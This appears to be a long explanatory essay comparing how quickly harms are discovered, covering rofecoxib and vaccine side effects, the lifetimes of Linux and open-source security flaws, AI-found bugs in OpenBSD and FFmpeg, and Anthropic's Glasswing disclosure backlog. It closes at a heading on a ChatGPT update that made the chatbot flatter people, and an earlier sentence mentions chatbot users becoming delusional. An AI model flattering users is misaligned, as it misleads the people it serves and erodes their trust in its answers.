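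### How a background rate hides a harm

Suppose that a harm strikes a fraction b of people anyway and that a product adds a fraction p. Among n users, about nb cases would have occurred without the product, and chance makes this number vary with a standard deviation of roughly √(nb). The np extra cases stand out by z standard deviations when

np = z√(nb), so

n = z²b/p².

If a product harms one user in 10,000 by causing something that already happens to one person in 100, an excess of three standard deviations requires n = 9 × 0.01 / 0.0001², or 9 million users. About 90,000 of them would have suffered the harm anyway, with a standard deviation of 300, and the product adds 900 cases.

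If the harm almost never happens otherwise, a single case is enough to arouse suspicion. By the rule of three, that takes about 3/p exposures, here 30,000, which is 300 times fewer. The gap widens as harms get rarer, since a harm ten times as rare needs ten times as many exposures if it has no background rate, but a hundred times as many if its background rate is high.

The vaccine shows how large the difference can be. The 25 cases among 20 million people come to one reported case per 800,000, so a first report could be expected after roughly 2.4 million vaccinations. If the vaccine had instead caused an extra heart attack or stroke in one person in 800,000 within four weeks of the injection, those cases would have been added to a much larger number of ordinary ones. At the rate in APPROVe's placebo group, about one person in 1,700 would have such an event in any four weeks anyway. By the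 formula, detecting the increase would then take about 3.5 billion vaccinations.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula accounts only for chance. In the 9-million example, the product increases the number of cases by 1%. If its users are 1% more prone to the harm than other people, because they are slightly older or smoke a little more, the data will look the same, no matter how many exposures there are. The same problem arises with delusions among chatbot users, some of whom would have become delusional anyway.

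But the formula does not explain the long wait over rofecoxib, because the drug's 80 million users provided more than enough exposure. In APPROVe, the background rate was 0.78 per 100 patient-years and the drug added 0.72, nearly doubling it. At these rates, the formula gives about 1,350 patient-years. A trial needs more, about 4,000 patient-years in each group, because it has to estimate the background rate from its own placebo group. VIGOR alone had 2,698 patient-years on rofecoxib, at a higher dose, and the difference appeared.

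A common harm can therefore be detected quickly if the product raises its rate enough and if someone counts the cases and knows how many to expect. In ordinary use, neither condition held for rofecoxib. *The Tell-Tale Heart* notes that in the early 2000s a doctor was very unlikely to connect a patient's heart attack with the drug and report it. Under-reporting alone would not have prevented detection. If doctors had reliably reported one heart attack in twenty, the 1,350 patient-years would have become 27,000, which rofecoxib must have passed very early. But nobody knew what share they reported. An analyst who cannot tell whether that share is 3% or 6% cannot detect a doubling of the risk, however many reports come in.

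Health records avoid this problem because they include patients whose doctors suspected nothing. Moslemzadeh and colleagues searched British general practice records for rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure, and found 3,218. They compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods, so that fixed traits such as sex or inherited risk could not distort the result. The link became statistically significant with two years of data. The more conventional method of comparing these patients with users who had not had such an event needed three years. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also cite a Danish study that could have detected the link with heart attacks after 18 months.

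A regulator would probably have detected the risk somewhat later than these dates suggest. The researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for, whereas a regulator in 2001 would have been watching many drugs for many harms and dealing with false alarms. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the method based on each patient's own history also exaggerates the risk while a drug is becoming more popular. That may be why their estimate after two years was a nearly fourfold risk, compared with 1.83-fold over the whole period.

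### What else differed

Several other differences also helped people find the vaccine's side effect sooner. The vaccine reached 20 million people in about ten weeks, while rofecoxib took more than five years to reach 80 million. This speed surely mattered for the clots, because with one reported case per 800,000 people, a slow rollout would have delayed the first report by months. Speed matters much less for rofecoxib, because a trial of ordinary size had shown the difference in heart attacks within ten months of launch.

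The clots appeared within weeks of vaccination, so doctors could easily connect the two events. It is less clear how long rofecoxib takes to do harm. Bresalier and colleagues found similar rates in the two groups for the first 18 months and a difference only afterwards. A later analysis with longer follow-up, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found that the relative risk did not change much over time and that the data were consistent with an early increase in risk. VIGOR, which had a median follow-up of nine months, also suggests an early effect, at least at the high dose. Even a delay of 18 months would account for less than a third of the time it took to confirm the harm.

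Doctors and regulators were also watching for side effects far more closely in 2021 than they had for rofecoxib, an arthritis drug, in 1999. Britain had an expert group working on how to monitor COVID-19 vaccines by May 2020, seven months before the first AstraZeneca dose, according to a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The regulator set up a dedicated reporting site and used vaccination records to track who had received which vaccine.

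Merck also had more money at stake than AstraZeneca. Rofecoxib brought Merck $2.5 billion in 2003, as PBS (2004) reported, and the company promoted it hard. Berman describes a television interview in which the former figure skater Dorothy Hamill praised the drug from a script Merck had written, without mentioning heart attacks. In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter about a campaign "that minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR, as quoted by the law firm BoyneClarke. Merck eventually withdrew the drug voluntarily, and said that it could probably have kept selling it with a new label. AstraZeneca had promised to make no profit on its vaccine during the pandemic, so it had less to lose from bad news. But governments badly needed people to accept vaccination, which gave them a reason to play down early reports.

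The numbers therefore rule out slow rollout as the main cause of rofecoxib's late confirmation, and they limit how much a delayed effect could explain. The two cases can't separate the effects of the background rate, doctors' alertness and the maker's incentives, because all three favoured faster discovery of the vaccine's side effect. These factors also affect one another, since doctors are more alert to an unusual illness and a company can more easily dispute the cause of a common one. Merck could plausibly credit naproxen for the difference in VIGOR only because nobody knew how many heart attacks to expect, whereas clots with low platelets were too unusual to explain away like that.

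Evidence from other drugs suggests that a side effect can be discovered sooner when the condition is rare among people not taking the drug, even without a pandemic to put doctors on guard. In Canada, remoxipride, which was linked to a rare blood disorder, left the market far sooner after approval than salmon calcitonin, which was linked to cancer.

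## Security flaws in Linux and other open-source software: how long they last

Doctors could at least see the heart attacks that rofecoxib caused, but most software vulnerabilities have no effects that ordinary users would notice. Researchers who study open-source software do have an advantage over drug regulators, because the projects keep a dated record of every change to their code. Researchers can often use this record to work out when a flaw entered a program as well as when someone fixed it.

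### Dating a flaw from the record of changes

Most projects record changes to their code in a system called Git. Each change is called a commit, which stores the altered lines, the author and the date. A vulnerability's lifetime runs from the commit that introduced it to the commit that fixed it.

The commit that fixed a flaw is usually easier to find than the one that introduced it. Publicly listed vulnerabilities have a CVE number, and often the fixing commit mentions that number or the public database links to the commit. To find the origin, researchers use a Git command called "blame", which shows the commit that last changed a given line. Suppose a fix in 2020 rewrites four lines, one last changed in 2012 and three last changed in 2016. The flaw may date from either year, or from neither, since a developer who forgets a safety check leaves no faulty line to trace.

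Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, averaged the candidate dates, giving more weight to commits that the command blamed more often. In the example, the average is 2015 and the estimated lifetime is five years. They tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins developers and other researchers had already traced. The errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so the estimate for any single flaw is unreliable. But over the whole set the errors mostly cancelled out, and the estimated average lifetime was only 117 days too long. An earlier method, which always took the most recent candidate, underestimated it by 347 days.

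A lifetime includes the time developers need to write the fix, but that is usually short. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, typically fix a confirmed vulnerability within hours or days. *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers* (Ruohonen and Alami, 2024) found that even regressions, which are bugs that break something that used to work, are fixed in under a month on average. A lifetime of several years is therefore a fair estimate of the discovery latency, unless somebody found the flaw earlier and did not report it.

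### A mean of four years

Alexopoulos and colleagues collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 projects and could estimate lifetimes for 5,436 of them. The mean lifetime was 4.1 years and the median was 3.0 years. The median is the figure to compare with the 4.2 years for new drugs, which is also a median. Project means ranged from 2.1 years for Chromium, the code on which Google builds its Chrome browser, to 8.7 years for the network tool tcpdump. The mean for the encryption library OpenSSL was 7.1 years. Linux, Firefox and Chromium accounted for 77% of the vulnerabilities, so the overall mean mostly reflects those three. If every project counts equally, the mean is 5.3 years.

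These differences aren't a reliable ranking of how carefully people check each project, because a flaw can't be older than the code that contains it. In the four projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues examined, lifetimes closely followed the average age of the code. Chromium's flaws may be young partly because its code is young.

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, as they would if every remaining flaw had the same constant discovery rate λ. The share still unfound after t years is then e^(−λt), and the mean lifetime is 1/λ. A mean of four years gives a rate of 0.25 a year, so a flaw still in the code has a 22% chance of being found in the next year. At that rate, half of the flaws last longer than 2.8 years (ln 2 / 0.25), 29% longer than five years and 8% longer than ten.

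With a constant rate of discovery, how long a flaw has already lasted doesn't affect how much longer it will last. A ten-year-old flaw still has a 22% chance of being found in the next year and will last another four years on average.

This model fits the data well. Up to about 9.6 years, the predicted share of flaws found by a given age stays within 2.5 percentage points of the observed share. But the data include only flaws that people found, and the age of the code cuts off the longest lifetimes, so the fit does not show that all flaws are equally easy to find.

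### Easy bugs and hard bugs

A much larger dataset fits the exponential model less well. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, measured the lifetimes of 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel. She used the "Fixes" tag, a line in which the developer who repairs a bug names the commit that introduced it. The tag removes most of the guesswork about when a bug was introduced, but only 28% of the kernel commits that mention a fix have one.

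Most of these bugs are not known vulnerabilities, and only 158 of the records include a CVE number. Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability depends partly on convention. The kernel project has issued its own CVE numbers since February 2024, and its guiding principle, as quoted by Przymus and colleagues, covers "anything that fixes a weakness or an unexpected result".

The mean lifetime in Qu's data was 2.1 years. The table compares her results with an exponential distribution that has the same mean, and with a mixture of two exponential distributions:

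| | Exponential | Qu's data | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found within a year | 38% | 57% | 60% |
| Median lifetime | 1.5 years | 0.7 years | 0.6 years |
| Older than 5 years when fixed | 9% | 13.5% | 13% |
| Older than 10 years when fixed | 1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Qu's data contain more bugs that people found quickly, and more that lasted very long, than the single exponential predicts. The mixture reproduces both. In it, 57% of the bugs are easy to find and last five months on average, while 43% are hard to find and last 4.3 years. Real bugs surely vary more, and other mixtures would fit about as well. But in any such mixture, people tend to find the easy bugs first, so the average discovery rate of the remaining bugs falls. In this one, it falls from about 1.4 a year to 0.23 after five years.

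Part of the long tail could arise because developers adopted the tag only in late 2013, so older bugs could enter the data only if they had lasted until then. However, Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) finds a similar pattern using only kernels released since the tag appeared. On average, 42% of the recorded fixes to a release came in its first 200 days. After that, the total number of fixes grew roughly as the cube root of time. By that formula, the rate of fixing is 37% lower two years after release than one year after, but only 6% lower after eleven years than after ten. If bug lifetimes followed a single exponential with a mean of 2.1 years, the rate would fall by 38% every year.

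Some Linux kernel bugs have lasted for decades. The kernel's Git record begins in April 2005, so developers who fix an older bug cite the record's first commit. *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history* (Corbet, 2022) reported 355 such fixes. LWN, the news site that published the article, repeated the count in 2025 and found 657. In under three years, developers had fixed about 300 more bugs that were at least 17 years old.

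Qu describes a bug in netfilter, the kernel's packet-filtering code, that was hard to reproduce. In August 2006, a developer fixing a different bug removed a line that released memory. The kernel could then sometimes count two uses of a record but release only one, so it never freed the memory. To reproduce the problem, a developer had to run a test script in a loop for about 20 minutes. The fix came in August 2025, 19 years after the error.

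The two studies disagree about whether some types of flaw last longer than others. Qu found that race conditions, bugs that appear only when two operations happen to overlap in time, last 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for deadlocks, which make part of the system freeze. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference between types within Linux, Firefox or Chromium, and concluded that people discover a project's vulnerabilities in random order. That conclusion is probably too strong, because timing-related flaws also lasted longest in their Linux data, with a mean of 5.2 years against 4.2 for flaws in checking input. They had fewer than 1,500 Linux vulnerabilities to divide among six types, which may have been too few to show a significant difference. More dangerous flaws do not seem to be found sooner, since Przymus and colleagues found almost no association between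 a kernel flaw's severity score and the time from its introduction to its fix.

### Why heavy use leaves rare faults in place

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a model that helps explain this mixture. Each fault in a program causes failures at its own rate, and these rates differ enormously. If a fault causes one failure every m hours of use on average, the chance that it has caused none after T hours is e^(−T/m). A fault has therefore almost certainly caused a failure by then if m is well below T, and almost certainly has not if m is well above T.

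Take an invented program with 400 faults, and assume that users report every failure and the maker then fixes the fault:

| One failure in | Faults at release | Left after 1 million hours of use | Left after 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 hours | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 million hours | 100 | 37 | 0 |
| 100 million hours | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| All faults | 400 | 136 | 90 |

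At release, the program fails about once an hour. After a million hours of use, it fails once every 26,000 hours. Its users would reasonably call it reliable, although a third of its faults remain. Extending use to ten million hours removes only 46 more faults.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults before they cause trouble comes from the few faults that cause frequent failures, and that users find these early. For code that had already been used for hundreds of months, he advised the typical customer to install a fix only after the fault had caused trouble, partly because fixes can introduce new faults, as one did in netfilter.

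This advice is sensible for accidents but not for attacks, because an attacker who knows of a fault that ordinary users trigger once in 100 million hours can trigger it at will.

### Has discovery become faster?

In Qu's data, none of the bugs introduced in 2010 were found within a year, compared with 31% of those introduced in 2014, 54% in 2018 and 69% in 2022. Qu warns that recent bugs cannot yet have long lifetimes, but she regards the rise as real progress, probably due to better testing tools and more reviewers.

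The zero is an artefact of the tag, which first appeared in its current form in October 2013, according to Corbet. A research dataset described in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) also begins that month, and LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release* shows no tagged fixes in the kernels of 2010. If someone fixed a 2010 bug within three months, the fix had no tag and Qu's program could not find it. The program could count only those 2010 bugs that lasted about three years or more, which also helps explain their average lifetime of 9.9 years.

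The 31% for 2014 is probably too low for the same reason, because developers were still adopting the tag. Smackerel of Opinion (2019), a developer's blog, shows the share of commits with a tag rising steadily to almost 12.5% in kernel version 4.20. A developer who fixed a 2014 bug in 2018 was therefore more likely to tag the fix than one who fixed it straight away.

By 2018 the tag was well established, so the main problem is that recent bugs have had less time to surface. When Qu collected her data in January 2026, the bugs of 2018 had been in the kernel for about 7.5 years and those of 2022 for about 3.5. In the two-group mixture, people have found 92% of bugs after 7.5 years and 81% after 3.5. If Qu had measured the 2018 bugs after 3.5 years, she would have missed the slowest finds, and the share found within a year would have been about 62% instead of 54%. So roughly half of the rise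 from 54% to 69% would have appeared without any improvement.

The other half may be real, although more consistent tagging could also have produced it. error27 (2025), the developer who invented the tag, notes in the comment *Fixes tags in networking* that many kernel teams now fold an early fix into the original commit before it reaches the main kernel. These very quick discoveries leave no record, so the figures may understate recent progress.

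Corbet's own count also changed as people found more bugs. In 2022 it suggested that each kernel since version 5.1 had fixed more old bugs than it introduced. In LWN's 2025 update, that starting point had moved to version 5.8.

### What fuzzing changed

Fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs, should find some of the faults that ordinary use misses. Modern fuzzers, which track the code each input reaches, came into wide use around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the lifetimes of memory errors, which fuzzers usually target, to rise at first as the tools found old flaws and then to fall. They saw neither in Linux up to 2020, where memory errors followed the same trend as other vulnerabilities.

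This is weak evidence that fuzzing doesn't help, partly because the tools keep improving. Researchers fuzzing the kernel's USB code reported a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019, and a newer tool then found more in kernels that others had already fuzzed extensively. A fuzzer found two of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities with a known origin, both USB flaws more than 13 years old. Each improvement uncovers more old flaws, which keeps the average age high. The same may happen with AI systems, which in 2026 found flaws as old as 27 years.

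Fuzzers also find many bugs that never receive a CVE number. Syzbot is an automated service that fuzzes the Linux kernel. *SoK* (2026), a study of how kernel bugs get fixed, counts 6,946 fixed bugs that syzbot reported and 364 reports still open. Alexopoulos and colleagues had only 1,473 Linux vulnerabilities, so their data may leave out much of what fuzzing achieved.

The average age of the flaws people find is a poor measure of how well they search. If a new tool suddenly exposed every twenty-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel, the average age would rise sharply even though the kernel would become much safer.

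### Flaws that somebody found in secret

Public records show when a flaw became public, but someone may have known about it for years before that. Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to the records of a private group that found vulnerabilities and wrote exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. Their study for the research organisation RAND, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, used records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. For 127 of these, they could analyse the time from the group's discovery of the flaw until an outsider found it and made it public. They allowed for flaws that were still secret when the study ended.

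The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8) and a median of 5.1. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

The study's best-known result is that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws each year. This doesn't agree with the 6.9-year average, which implies 13% or 14% a year if the rate is constant. At a constant 5.7%, the average flaw would stay secret for about 17 years. The lower figure is the median of the yearly percentages, which varied widely, and a median gives little weight to years with many discoveries. Shorter periods also give lower annual rates. The median for 90-day periods was 0.87%, which would compound to only 3.5% a year, and the median for 30-day periods was zero. The calculation also seems to have included some exploits that Ablon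 and Bogart left out of the lifetime analysis, such as those whose flaws had disappeared when developers rewrote the code. For flaws like those in the study, 13% or 14% is the better estimate.

If every flaw had the same constant discovery rate, flaws that lasted an average of four years from their introduction would also last an average of four years from their secret discovery by a private group. The RAND flaws lasted longer. One reason may be that many flaws that were easy to find were already gone by the time the group looked, leaving mostly hard ones. The studies also covered different flaws, since Alexopoulos and colleagues averaged only those that developers had fixed, and many of the RAND exploits were for Windows.

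In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, who sells undisclosed flaws, said that in his experience they last closer to one year on average and three years at most. He may deal in software that more people search for flaws. He may also count flaws that were removed when code was rewritten, which makes an exploit useless even if nobody discovered the flaw.

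### Many users and many readers

Qu's averages for different parts of the kernel only partly fit the open-source saying that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. Bugs last 1.4 years in graphics code and 4.2 years in the code for CAN bus, a network used in cars and industrial machines, which seems to fit. But bugs in the code for IPv4, the internet protocol that almost every connected computer uses, last 3.6 years. Adams's model may explain why. Billions of users who all send ordinary traffic exercise the same paths through the code repeatedly and rarely reach the others. Graphics code is fuzzed more, as Qu points out, and many of its bugs are probably visible on the screen.

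People who know the code well may find its bugs sooner. *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026) reports that bugs lasted 0.88 years on average when the person who introduced them also fixed them, compared with 2.59 years when someone else did. This may be because people know their own code better. It may also be because they work on it mostly in the months after writing it, and many will have moved on by the time a ten-year-old bug is found. Qu also identified 117 prolific developers who fixed bugs that were 1.1 years old on average, but she selected them partly for fixing young bugs, so this figure can't show that expert readers speed up discovery.

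The RAND data allow a more direct comparison because they cover both open-source and closed programs. Secret flaws lasted 6.5 years on average in open-source programs and 6.9 years in closed ones. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate advantage for open code, but there is no sign that public access to the code made these flaws much easier to find.

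## The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that an AI found in 2026

Flaws can survive for decades even in code that experts read closely. OpenBSD is an open-source operating system known mainly for its security, yet from 1998 until March 2026 it contained a flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the flaw and the search.

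### Two errors that were harmless on their own

When one computer sends data to another over the internet, it numbers the bytes, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. Under a standard proposed in 1996, the receiver can acknowledge separate ranges, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, which shows the sender that only bytes 11 to 14 are missing. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps. A new acknowledgement can remove a gap from the list or add one at the end.

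The first error was that OpenBSD checked whether the end of an acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start. This was harmless on its own, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The second error occurred when a single acknowledgement removed the only gap on the list and also added a new one. The code then tried to attach the new gap to the one it had just removed, and the whole system crashed. It looked impossible for one acknowledgement to do both, because the acknowledged range would have to start at or before the beginning of the gap and also after the last byte acknowledged so far, which comes later than the gap.

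But the byte numbers run in a circle, starting again from zero after about 4.3 billion. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by going the shorter way round, just as 11 comes before 12 on a clock face and 1 comes after it. If the gap starts at 12 and the last acknowledged byte is at 1, half past six is five and a half hours before the first and five and a half hours after the second, so a range that starts there meets both conditions.

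The numbers that OpenBSD compares are never that far apart in legitimate traffic, so ordinary use had practically no chance of triggering the flaw. Operators would have noticed a crash, but Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, thinks the flaw has probably never caused one. A reviewer who noticed only one of the two errors could reasonably have dismissed it, because the missing check seemed harmless and the second error seemed impossible to trigger.

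The fix took three lines of code. OpenBSD (2026) published it on 25 March, two weeks before Anthropic announced the discovery, with a one-line notice that invalid acknowledgements "could crash the kernel". The first public report and the fix came on the same day, so the flaw's discovery latency equals its lifetime.

### A thousand runs for under $20,000

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a program's source code and asked it, in effect, to find a vulnerability. In a typical run, the model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. Each run focused on a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

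The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could know in advance which run would succeed, so the price of the discovery should include the other runs too. If there were about 40 findings, they cost roughly $500 each, but this was the most serious of them, and finding one flaw that serious took the whole $20,000. These figures leave out the pay of the people who checked the results. One success is also a weak basis for a price, because a thousand runs on another project might find nothing comparable.

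Carlini and colleagues spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, an open-source library that nearly every major video service uses. One flaw they found was in its decoder for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into slices. The decoder records in a table which slice each part of the picture belongs to, using 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice gets that number. But an attacker can build a frame with so many slices that one is numbered 65,535, which makes the decoder write outside its allotted memory. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn this into a working attack.

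The double meaning dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when someone reorganised the code in 2010, so the flaw's lifetime was 16 years, not 23. Researchers fuzzed FFmpeg heavily in that time. Modern fuzzers build on inputs that reach new code, but a frame with 60,000 slices probably runs much the same code as a frame with six, so this method would not guide a fuzzer towards the flaw.

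### How cheaper search makes an old average obsolete

For flaws like these, the discovery rate depends almost entirely on search. Suppose that searchers spend B dollars a year on a program, that a run costs c dollars, and that each run has a small chance s of finding a particular flaw. The discovery rate is then about

B × s / c per year.

A budget of $5,000 a year pays for 250 runs at $20 each. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, the discovery rate is 0.25 a year and the flaw lasts four years on average. If runs become five times cheaper and twice as likely to succeed, while the flaw and the program's users stay the same, the rate rises to 2.5 a year and the average wait falls to about five months.

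Language models have quickly become better at finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), they found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025, and over 85% in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Claude model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. The four-year average for open-source flaws comes from data that end before these results, so it is a poor guide to how long a flaw will last now.

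As with fuzzers, better search can also raise the average age of the flaws people find for a while. Take an invented, long-established program whose developers introduce 100 flaws a year. Sixty of these are easy to find and last six months on average. The other 40 are hard to find and last ten years on average, so the code contains about 400 hard flaws at any time. A new tool then cuts the average wait for a hard flaw from ten years to one:

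| | Flaws found in the year | Average age when found | Hard flaws left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 4.3 years | 400 |
| First year | 328 | 8.1 years | 172 |
| Second year | 184 | 6.0 years | 89 |
| Third year | 131 | 3.7 years | 58 |
| Fifth year | 104 | 1.3 years | 42 |
| Long run | 100 | 0.7 years | 40 |

The average age nearly doubles in the first year and is still above its old level in the second. The last column shows the improvement from the start, but nobody can count the flaws left in a real program.

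The example assumes that developers keep introducing flaws at the same pace. Nick Mo of Ridge Security, quoted in SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026), points out that AI also writes a great deal of new code, which contains new vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues expect that in the long run developers will use AI to fix flaws before new code ships. If they do, many flaws will never be counted in the lifetime statistics.

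### The surge of 2026

The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

Forecasters had expected fewer CVEs. In February the security association FIRST predicted about 60,000 for the year, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000, according to Computer Weekly. By June the forecast had risen to about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. Five months later the count was already about 50% above the June forecast.

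Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October, exceeding its previous record for a whole year, 1,261 in 2020 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November, which brought the year's total above 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, it had averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft gives AI much of the credit.

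AI is probably the main cause of the wider surge too. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to AI-assisted search. But APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other causes, including organisations clearing their backlogs of unpublished entries and researchers looking at projects that few people had checked before. Jericho (2026) also points out that some of the Linux kernel's entries are not real vulnerabilities.

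VulnCheck finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but if that share holds steady while the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number exploited also doubles. None of these totals includes the flaws' ages, so they can't show whether lifetimes have begun to fall.

### Waiting for confirmation and repair

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April to give selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. It began with about 50 partners, who had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, according to Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after each project. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals:

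| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms have reviewed only about one candidate in six, and Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". Anthropic has sent 3,225 of the reports without waiting for the firms to review them, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers have patched about one reported flaw in eight.

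The backlog of unpatched reports is growing. According to Coopersmith's (2026) message *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, maintainers patched another 532, or about three a day, while the number of unpatched reports rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, clearing the existing reports would take nearly four years, about as long as an average open-source flaw used to last in total. The real wait should be shorter, since some reports will prove to be false alarms and maintainers can use AI to write patches. Still, most of the delay for these flaws now comes after they are found.

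The lifetime of such a flaw is no longer a fair estimate of its discovery latency, because a lifetime that ends in 2027 may include many months when the flaw was on Anthropic's list or in a maintainer's inbox. Attackers may find the same flaw during those months. Separate groups do find the same flaws. VulnCheck reports that another group, AISLE, found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

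Microsoft's thousands of fixes suggest that repair can speed up when a company owns the code and can pay engineers to work on it. Many open-source projects can't pay engineers. Checking findings carefully before reporting them may also help. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen says that he reported 120 flaws from his own AI-assisted search of 15 open-source projects, after checking each one, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. His effort was much smaller than Anthropic's, however, and Anthropic has struggled to check every finding at scale.

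### The dispute over Glasswing's results

The sharpest criticism comes from Patrick Garrity, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He traced only 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 217 flaws were marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, while 4,866 that Anthropic had reported were still open. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained only 15 fixes, while Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 new candidate flaws.

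Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment, but its published figures and definitions address part of this. The ledger's 217 is lower than the dashboard's 629 patches, which include fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. More than half of the open reports entered the ledger after early September, so many maintainers had less than two months to act. Garrity also took a jump in duplicates, from 2 to about 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. According to longform.social, the company said in May, when there were even fewer fixes, that the usual 90-day period for repairs was still running, that its count missed some patches, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

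The low rate of exploitation is weak evidence against the project, since its purpose is to get flaws fixed before attackers use them. As Cornelißen points out, VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Garrity's points about the quality of the reports and the work they create are better supported. Anthropic's 94.2% confirmation rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Results were much worse for the data-transfer tool curl. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had published 34 of them by early November. Of those 34, he judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and 6 to be of low severity, and he had 9 still to assess. Severity ratings are also in dispute. In April, outside experts had agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198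 reports. In a later analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

In October Anthropic opened a service called OSS Scanner, which sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them. Reports no longer wait for that review, but maintainers have to check them themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service only to those that can keep up.

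Steven Swift of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted by SecureWorld, objected in April that outsiders could not test Anthropic's claims because the company had not released the model. His objection was fair for the thousands of flaws that Anthropic could not yet describe, but it is weaker for the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws, which anyone can now check in the code. Garrity himself accepts that AI is good at finding vulnerabilities.

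## Faulty updates to ChatGPT and Claude: found in days and in weeks

OpenBSD's ordinary users had almost no chance of running into its 27-year-old flaw. In late April 2025, by contrast, anyone who talked to ChatGPT could run into a new fault within a few messages, and OpenAI withdrew the update about five days after it began releasing it. But other chatbot faults have lasted for weeks or months despite millions of users.

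### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

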